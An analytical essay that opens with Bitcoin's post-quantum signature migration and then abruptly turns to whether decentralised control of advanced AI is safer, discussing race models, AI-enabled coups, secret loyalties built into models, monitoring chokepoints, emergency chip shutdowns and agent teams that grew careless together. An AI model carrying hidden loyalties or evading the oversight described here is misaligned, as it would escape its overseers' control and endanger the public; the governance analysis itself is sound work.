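Work on post-quantum signatures for Bitcoin is still at the first stage. On 3 December nine developers made it their top priority and promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027. Coin Insider's *Nine Bitcoin Developers Make Post-Quantum Signatures Top Priority, Target January 2027 Proposals* reports that they knew of no concrete attacks and had no inside information. They signed as individuals, and adoption will depend on Bitcoin's users. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target* notes that two related drafts, from December 2024 and February 2026, still have no activation dates.

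Some of the delay is reasonable, because a new scheme may be worse than the old one. In 2022, according to DL News, researchers broke a candidate for NIST's post-quantum signatures in 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with the help of AI, that significantly weakened another candidate, HAWK. A proposal on a developers' mailing list, *Algorithm Agility for Bitcoin to maintain security*, would reduce this risk by adding one conservative scheme, SLH-DSA, as a backup and choosing a permanent replacement later. However, post-quantum signatures are usually much larger than current ones, and every full participant has to store them.

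Large custodians can move faster. After the government's warning, River, a financial company, began moving about 32,000 bitcoins to addresses whose keys have never been public, and the exchange Binance announced a similar move. Neither needed a change to Bitcoin's rules. Concentrated holdings help here, because a few companies can protect coins that belong to many customers. Ethereum has a similar advantage in its Foundation, which has a dedicated post-quantum team and test networks, according to *Bitcoin Dev Response to Quantum Risk Now Accelerating Quickly*.

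The thirty-three days Ethereum took to reverse the theft from The DAO are a poor guide to how long a switch to new signatures would take. The fork moved the ether automatically, and most users only had to update their software. But no update can safely move coins to a new key if their owner does not respond.

The network would then have to decide what to do with the coins left behind. If it keeps accepting the old signatures after somebody has broken them, thieves can take the coins. If it rejects them, owners who were slow, ill or unaware of the change lose their coins. The researcher Tadge Dryja has explored asking owners to prove that they know a further secret, such as the seed from which their wallet calculates its keys. A strict test would make some coins unspendable because their owners can't pass it, while a looser one would let thieves pass too.

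Old, unused coins may also still have living owners. In the week of the announcement, 9,450 bitcoins that miners had earned in 2009 and 2010 moved for the first time. A bank could ask the owners of dormant accounts for identification and issue new keys, but Bitcoin has no record of who owns its coins.

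## Arguments on whether decentralised control makes advanced AI safer

Suppose that five laboratories each hold an AI that could do something irreversible, such as releasing a new organism into the wild. The release would be a disaster, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Under dispersed ownership any of them may act alone, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%.

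Now suppose that they share the decision and three of the five must agree. At least three have to make the same mistake, and the chance is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.1%.

A single owner would make the mistake 5% of the time. In this example, the mistake is more than four times as likely under dispersed ownership as under a single owner, and about forty times less likely under the vote, although people call both arrangements decentralised.

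These figures hold if the laboratories err independently. Their errors would be correlated if all five relied on the same flawed safety test or asked the same AI model for advice. In the table, all five adopt one common judgement in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest. The common judgement is wrong 5% of the time.

| Cases with a common judgement | Any one may act | Three of five must agree | Single owner |
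|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 19% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 14% | 2.6% | 5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors make dispersed ownership a little safer, because the five laboratories behave more like one. But the same errors quickly reduce the advantage of voting. If the laboratories think alike in just a fifth of cases, the vote is nine times as risky as it is when they err independently.

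### When acting alone is dangerous, and when it helps

Dispersed ownership carries a risk even when everyone has good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all care only about the common good and can each take some step that affects the rest. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only the most optimistic agent has to decide in favour of it. With twenty laboratories instead of five, the chance of the disaster above rises to 64%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most highly and has therefore often paid too much.

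Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. One objection is that many valuable acts were unilateral. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

Freedom to act alone is valuable when most people are too cautious or have something to hide, and when a mistake can be corrected afterwards. Suppose it is right to publish a warning about a dangerous product, but each of five people independently has a 60% chance of wrongly opposing it. If any one of them may publish, the warning comes out 92% of the time. If three must agree, it comes out 32% of the time. A mistaken warning can be withdrawn. Publishing the weights of an AI model is closer to releasing an organism, since neither the organism nor the copies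 of the weights can be recalled.

### A race between laboratories

Laboratories may also take risks knowingly, because caution could cost them the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has four main variables:

- *Capability*, *c*. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
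- *Safety*, *s*. Each team chooses a level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow it down.
- *Disaster*. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- *Enmity*, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

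The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

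*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *e* = 0.5, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
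| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, as would reducing the enmity between them.

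This is a good argument against many rival owners, but not a fair comparison with a single owner. A team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so in the model a monopoly is perfectly safe. The model leaves out what the winner of a successful project does to everyone else.

### The case against a single owner

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to help. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The three authors worry that leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. They also worry that an insider could build secret loyalties into a model, which might pass them on to the successors it helps to design. Finally, a small group might keep for itself the AI that is best at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

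No coup of this kind has happened, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI will be able to do. But the case is strongest if the AI obeys perfectly, which is the outcome that much safety research aims for, so it does not depend on AI escaping control.

Secrecy makes abuse easier, because outsiders cannot object to what they don't know about. Having a single owner also means that an attacker needs to capture only one laboratory. If a spy or a corrupt insider has a 10% chance of gaining control of any given laboratory, the risk with one laboratory in charge is 10%. If five laboratories share control and any use of the AI requires three of them, the risk falls to 0.9%. If all five hold complete copies, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, though someone who captured only one would face four others with the same AI. Whether those four could protect anyone depends on whether the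 AI is more useful for attack or for defence.

*AI-Enabled Coups* mainly proposes checks on whoever runs the AI: rules that forbid the AI to help with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several institutions instead of one. None of these requires publishing the model's weights, so the argument against concentrated control supports shared decision-making more directly than open models.

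### Open or closed development

People concerned about concentration have nonetheless often recommended openness. An early example is *Open Source AI*, written in 2007 or later by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard argues that the designers of a superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. People who act for others are tempted to serve themselves, he argues, and the usual protection is to make them work in public. He also doubts that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly as it developed, so he considers it the next best thing to let as many people as possible look for flaws.

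Hibbard disagreed with those who wanted to keep AI secret, as with nuclear weapons. He argued that an elite gains little by using such weapons, since they only destroy, but would gain a great deal by using AI selfishly. He admitted that openness would also help malicious people, but expected competent and well-meaning people to build better AI and use it to stop them. He thought progress would be gradual enough for a public debate, and that democratic governments would win any race because they had the most resources.

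The point about nuclear weapons is still convincing, but the forecast about governments is not, since private companies build the leading models. Searching for flaws has also become harder. A reader can follow the instructions in Hibbard's open-source software line by line, but most of a modern model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read in this way. Open weights are useful because they let outsiders test and alter a model, but publishing them does not expose the design as publishing his source code did.

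Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, preferred openness but called this an intuition. They distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and listed ways a closed project could fail, such as outsiders seizing it, its leaders being subverted, or a member defecting. In response to the fear that terrorists would use open-source AGI, they noted that terrorist groups make little use of the public instructions for many dangerous technologies, apparently because few of their members have the skill to turn published knowledge into a working device. They acknowledged that they could not estimate how strong this protection was. It is probably weaker for AI than for published instructions, because a capable AI can supply some of the missing skill.

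They also thought it very unlikely that governments would ban AGI research, because countries would fear falling behind and nobody could define what to ban. A workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on a test that would separate early AGI from ordinary software. So far they have been right about a ban on research, but governments have found other ways to intervene that don't require a definition of AGI. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of leading models by August 2026, on criteria it had not specified.

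Goertzel and Pitt cited Bitcoin as a network that keeps working as long as most of its participants follow the original design. They hoped that a community of AIs with similar ethics would likewise correct a member that went wrong, but accepted that this would fail if one AI suddenly became much more intelligent than the rest. They also considered the most centralised arrangement in the debate, an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity and forcibly prevent the premature creation of anything smarter. They did not know how it could come to power ethically.

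### Bostrom on what openness costs

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, separated two problems that earlier writers had mixed. The control problem is to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is to ensure that the people it empowers use it for the common good. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) argues that publishing code and research would ease the political problem in one respect, because a small group would be less likely to capture all the benefits, but would make the control problem harder.

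Bostrom's main reason is that openness shortens the leader's lead. In the race model with public information, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. If the leader's publications help the second team narrow the gap to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to add after the rest of the AI works. Only a developer with a lead of more than six months can add it and stay ahead. A mechanism that makes the AI a hundred times slower poses the same problem.

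Some people hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep each other in check. Bostrom replied that open development makes it easier for everyone to build on the same code, so all the AIs might have the same flaw. The bottom row of the voting table shows this case, in which five judges are no better than one. He added that a balance among AIs need not benefit people, just as competition among many humans did little for other hominid species.

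Openness also affects who is likely to develop advanced AI first. Suppose an AI requires three new ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each within some period. A team of ten equally good researchers has a 65% chance of finding each. If both work in secret and need all three ideas, the team is about 275 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups when ideas are scarce, but it helps whoever owns the machines when computing power is scarce, since everyone has the ideas. Training a leading model currently takes very large data centres, so open research alone would leave much of the power with big companies and states.

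Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans, and thought that openness about code did little harm while powerful AI was still far off. A laboratory could publish early and stop later, but then others could not treat its early openness as a promise to share the final benefits, because they would know it might stop.

### Checks and balances among AIs

Mark Miller, who had designed markets for programs with Drexler, wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) with Peterson and Duettmann, two colleagues from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. They describe civilisation as a superintelligence made of people, companies, states and machines, with no single goal. It works tolerably well, they argue, because most of its dealings are voluntary, so people usually take part only if they expect to gain.

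From this they drew an objection to building one supreme AI with the right goals. If people can constrain the first AGI well enough to make it benevolent, they can also constrain it not to take over. They could then give many parties their own AGIs, each with different purposes and none able to dominate. The model was the US Constitution, whose framers aimed to prevent tyranny rather than to design the best possible government. This approach would also avoid having to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years.

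The argument is persuasive about goals but too hasty about constraints. If an AGI has a thousand copies with different owners, any of those owners may remove the constraints on their copy, whereas a single AGI has only one owner who could do so. Peterson and colleagues saw part of this difficulty and made secure computing a condition of their plan. They pointed to seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, and to Bitcoin and Ethereum, which had grown up under constant attack. They argued that a proof like seL4's holds however intelligent the attacker is. That is true only while the proof's assumptions hold, and some of the assumptions behind today's ledgers are cryptographic and unproven. The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 show that an attacker's intelligence can matter there.

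They also raised a problem that the Constitution's framers never faced. Markets serve people who have skills or capital to offer, and AGI might make human skills worthless. They therefore suggested giving every living person an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. The proposal is odd, but it follows from their argument, because a balance of power among AIs gives the AIs no economic reason to serve people who have nothing to trade.

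Decentralised AI can still have a central regulator. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, considers whether one international body should regulate AI or several should share the work. A central body would have more political weight and would stop companies from choosing the mildest regulator. It might also be slow and brittle, and strict rules could keep important countries from joining. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could do better than a fragmented system, but that a badly designed one might be worse and hard to replace. ICANN's record supports this concern about bad design, since its board abolished its own elections.

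### A pause or a national lead

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that an AI may become able to design and build its own successor sooner than most institutions are ready for, though Anthropic does not consider this inevitable. The company wants the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced work, but says in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026) that several well-funded laboratories in several countries must agree to stop on the same terms. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic says that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

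In the race model, this amounts to all the teams raising *s* together, because a team that does so alone is likely to lose. A few large owners would share the decision, but each would find it difficult to check that the others had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that the huge computing infrastructure behind leading models complicates monitoring. That infrastructure surely also helps, since inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than thousands of home computers. Getting rival states to admit the inspectors is likely to be harder.

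OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes national institutions instead of a pause. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it could only recommend safeguards, not approve or block a release, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. According to a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan is written as a list of duties, although these are steps that must happen in sequence and have unstated prerequisites. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that certain safety standards should take priority if meeting them requires slowing the growth of capabilities.

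Goertzel sums up the two positions as "slow down" and "let us win". This is roughly fair to Anthropic, whose condition he acknowledges, but it omits OpenAI's stated willingness to slow down. His better criticism is that training a model to favour defence gives little protection once somebody else holds the weights, because they can train the tendency away. This is true, but it counts more against open weights than against OpenAI's closed models.

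He also argues that a national lead achieves little because capabilities spread to everyone within months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models do trail the leading public ones by some months, and a few companies hold stronger models than they release. Those months have some value, because a company that finds in its own laboratory that a model can break into hospital computers can help the hospitals before an open model can do the same. But Bostrom's six-month safety project would use up much or all of the lead over open models, and the lead over the nearest closed rival may be even shorter.

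Keeping the strongest models private reduces the 23% risk in the opening example, since fewer parties can act. But it increases the danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, since those parties have abilities that nobody else can match or inspect. Giving independent testers access to unreleased models would reduce the secrecy without giving everybody a copy. But the testers could only describe the danger unless they also had the power to intervene.

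### Goertzel's seven hinges

In 2012 Goertzel called his preference for openness an intuition, but by 2026 he had a more systematic case. He argues that decentralisation can be safe or unsafe, depending on seven "hinges". He claims that his own design, the Hyperon AI system running on the ASI:Chain blockchain, does well on all of them. By his modest standard, the AI need not share human values as long as it does not destroy or terribly harm humanity.

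If the first AGI needs an enormous data centre, governments could monitor it as a chokepoint. Goertzel expects Hyperon to run on ordinary scattered machines, which would leave them nothing to monitor. The evidence so far favours data centres, since models trained over the internet have been much weaker. This does not refute Goertzel, because Hyperon uses other methods, but Hyperon has yet to overtake the leading models. He also treats the loss of the chokepoint as a fact to which everyone must adapt. Hyperon's success would itself cause that loss, so he needs to show that building it is wise, not only that a pause would be unenforceable afterwards.

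*Observability* is the ability of people to see what an AI is doing. Much of Hyperon's reasoning consists of explicit logical steps and small programs, which a person can read more easily than the parameters of a language model. This advantage doesn't depend on decentralisation, because a company could run Hyperon in one building. Readable steps are also of little use if nobody reads them, and in the experiments with teams of AI agents, patients went untreated partly because no agent had the job of checking the whole program.

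Goertzel doesn't claim to know whether AI takeoff, in which AI improves itself, will be gradual or sudden. He argues that people can follow Hyperon's improvements as they happen, which is safer at any speed. But people must also be able to respond in time. If a network's members need weeks to vote, seeing a change that takes an afternoon is of little use to them. A network can be halted at once, as Bittensor was, only if somebody has central power to halt it.

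*Forkability* is whether someone can take a copy of a system and use it alone. Goertzel accepts that this is possible with ordinary open weights. He argues that his network would be safer because much of its value would lie in shared knowledge, reputations and cooperation between agents, which a copy would lose. He concedes that a determined state might rebuild enough of this elsewhere. This is a large concession because states are among the parties that people most fear would copy such a system.

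Goertzel expects a network to improve faster as more people join, so that it stays ahead of any small group that breaks away with a stolen copy. At present, though, a few companies are ahead of a much larger open community, mainly because they have more computing power in one place. Additional participants also help less if they make the same errors, as happened with the forecasting bots.

The safety of decentralised control depends partly on whether an early advantage helps attackers or defenders more. Thousands of independent observers might quickly find and repair a software flaw, but Goertzel admits that they could not recall a released virus. He imagines a group whose stolen AI has a tenth of the network's intelligence, which might still be enough to design a biological weapon. This is his most serious concession, because the network's general superiority does not help if a defector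 needs only one deadly ability. Peterson and colleagues had suggested monitoring for such weapons with automatic agents that reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. This might protect privacy, but they said it would be difficult to build, and it would have to cover even small laboratories.

Stewardship concerns whether the people in charge are competent and want what is good for everyone. Goertzel argues that companies serve their shareholders and states serve themselves, while a network pursues some blend of its participants' aims. He concedes that large token holders can take control of a network and that he has no proven solution. ASI:Chain is supposed to prevent this by weighting votes by reputation and setting constitutional limits. In existing projects, a handful of accounts often hold a majority, so the new design should be presumed vulnerable until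 shown otherwise. Even a perfectly equal network would represent only its participants, and its AI might also harm other people.

The list is useful even to someone who rejects Goertzel's answers, because it identifies which facts would change the conclusion. If AGI needed only cheap hardware and stolen copies were weak, his case would be much stronger. He also compares his network with two weak alternatives, a secretive company and an uncontrolled release of open weights, and gives less attention to a closed laboratory under outside inspection.

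### A network that is hard to copy

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes "cryptographic laterality" to strengthen his earlier argument where it was weak, on copying. The proposal concerns inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses the next step from a vast number of possible ones. He thinks a good controller has to learn from experience in many fields, and that this makes it both the most valuable part of Hyperon and the most dangerous to lose.

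His plan is to split the controller between many computers and never put it back together:

1. The network divides the controller's secret numbers among the computers by secret sharing, the method that Szabo had suggested for keys.
2. When an AI agent needs to know what to do next, a large enough group of computers calculates the answer jointly, each using only its own shares. This is called secure multiparty computation.
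3. The agent receives only the next step, such as which question to send where, or a refusal.
4. Riskier tasks need a larger group. A question about dangerous biology might require computers with expertise in biology, chemistry, security and ethics, as well as a vote by the network's governing body.

Computers can calculate with a secret number that none of them has access to. In a toy example, the secret is 7 and three computers hold the shares 3, 9 and −5, which add up to 7. To multiply the secret by 2, each computer doubles its own share, giving 6, 18 and −10, which add up to 14.

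But anyone who knows that the input was 2 and the answer 14 can work out the secret. Goertzel recognises a larger version of this problem, called distillation, in which an adversary observes many answers and trains an imitation. He would limit how much each answer reveals, restrict the number of questions and keep the controller changing. These steps would slow an imitator, but he has not measured by how much.

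For the riskiest abilities, the plan would replace dispersed ownership with shared decision-making. Nobody could use the controller alone, so the opening example would move from the 23% rule towards the 0.1% rule. Goertzel acknowledges other gaps. An authorised group could still ask for something terrible, and one party could form a group by itself through a Sybil attack. One carelessly handled log file could expose the controller. The protection would also be weakest at the start, when the network had not yet learned much that a copy would lack.

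The proposal has another drawback, which he does not discuss at length. The first part of his argument relied on everyone being able to inspect the system's thinking, but here the most powerful part exists nowhere in readable form. His planned audit layer, with records and partial disclosures, would allow some inspection, but an auditor could not simply read the controller and look for a bad goal. The proposal improves forkability partly by reducing observability. It also assumes that a controller spread over many computers can be almost as capable as one in a single place. If it isn't, a rival with an ordinary data centre will overtake the network, and the dangerous ability will be available elsewhere.

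### Defensive technology and supervised markets

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, more secure software and tools for checking claims. He argued that if defence is strong enough relative to attack, a world with many owners of powerful AI becomes less dangerous, and people have less reason to accept a single authority to protect them.

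This is a sensible policy whichever side is right, because the same defences work against a stolen model, an open one and a corrupt laboratory. But the defences may not be ready in time, since an AI can learn to design a pathogen in one training run, while fitting every school and hospital with air-cleaning equipment takes years. Defence can also depend on central action, as when a government pays for vaccines.

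Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) adds a proposal for shutting down large AI chips in an emergency. Each chip would contain a component that lets it run only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would serve every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines to benefit a rival. The plan would depend on a chokepoint, the large chips, because it could not reach consumer hardware. In that respect it is closer to Anthropic's plan than to Goertzel's.

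*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that general intelligence might first appear in a group of narrower agents that hire and instruct each other, rather than in a single system. Miller and Drexler imagined something similar in 1988. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do. The paper therefore proposes controlled markets in which agents have lasting identities and reputations, their transactions leave records, and circuit breakers can stop trading when something goes wrong.

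The experiments with agent teams support the premise, since agents that were careful alone became less careful in groups. They also partly support the remedy, because clear rules and an agent with authority over safety often helped. But a market with a circuit breaker needs an operator. If one company runs the market, it gains control over all the agents in it, including its competitors' agents.

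Buterin's weekly signatures are one way to divide such a power, but they would sometimes stop the world's large AI chips unnecessarily, and the opening model can be used to estimate how often. If each of the three bodies has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous week, all three do so in about one in 8,000 such weeks. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a safe week, at least one refuses in 14% of safe weeks, so the chips stop about once every seven weeks. Letting any two of the three approve would cut false stops to 0.7% of safe weeks but raise wrong approvals to 0.7% of dangerous weeks.
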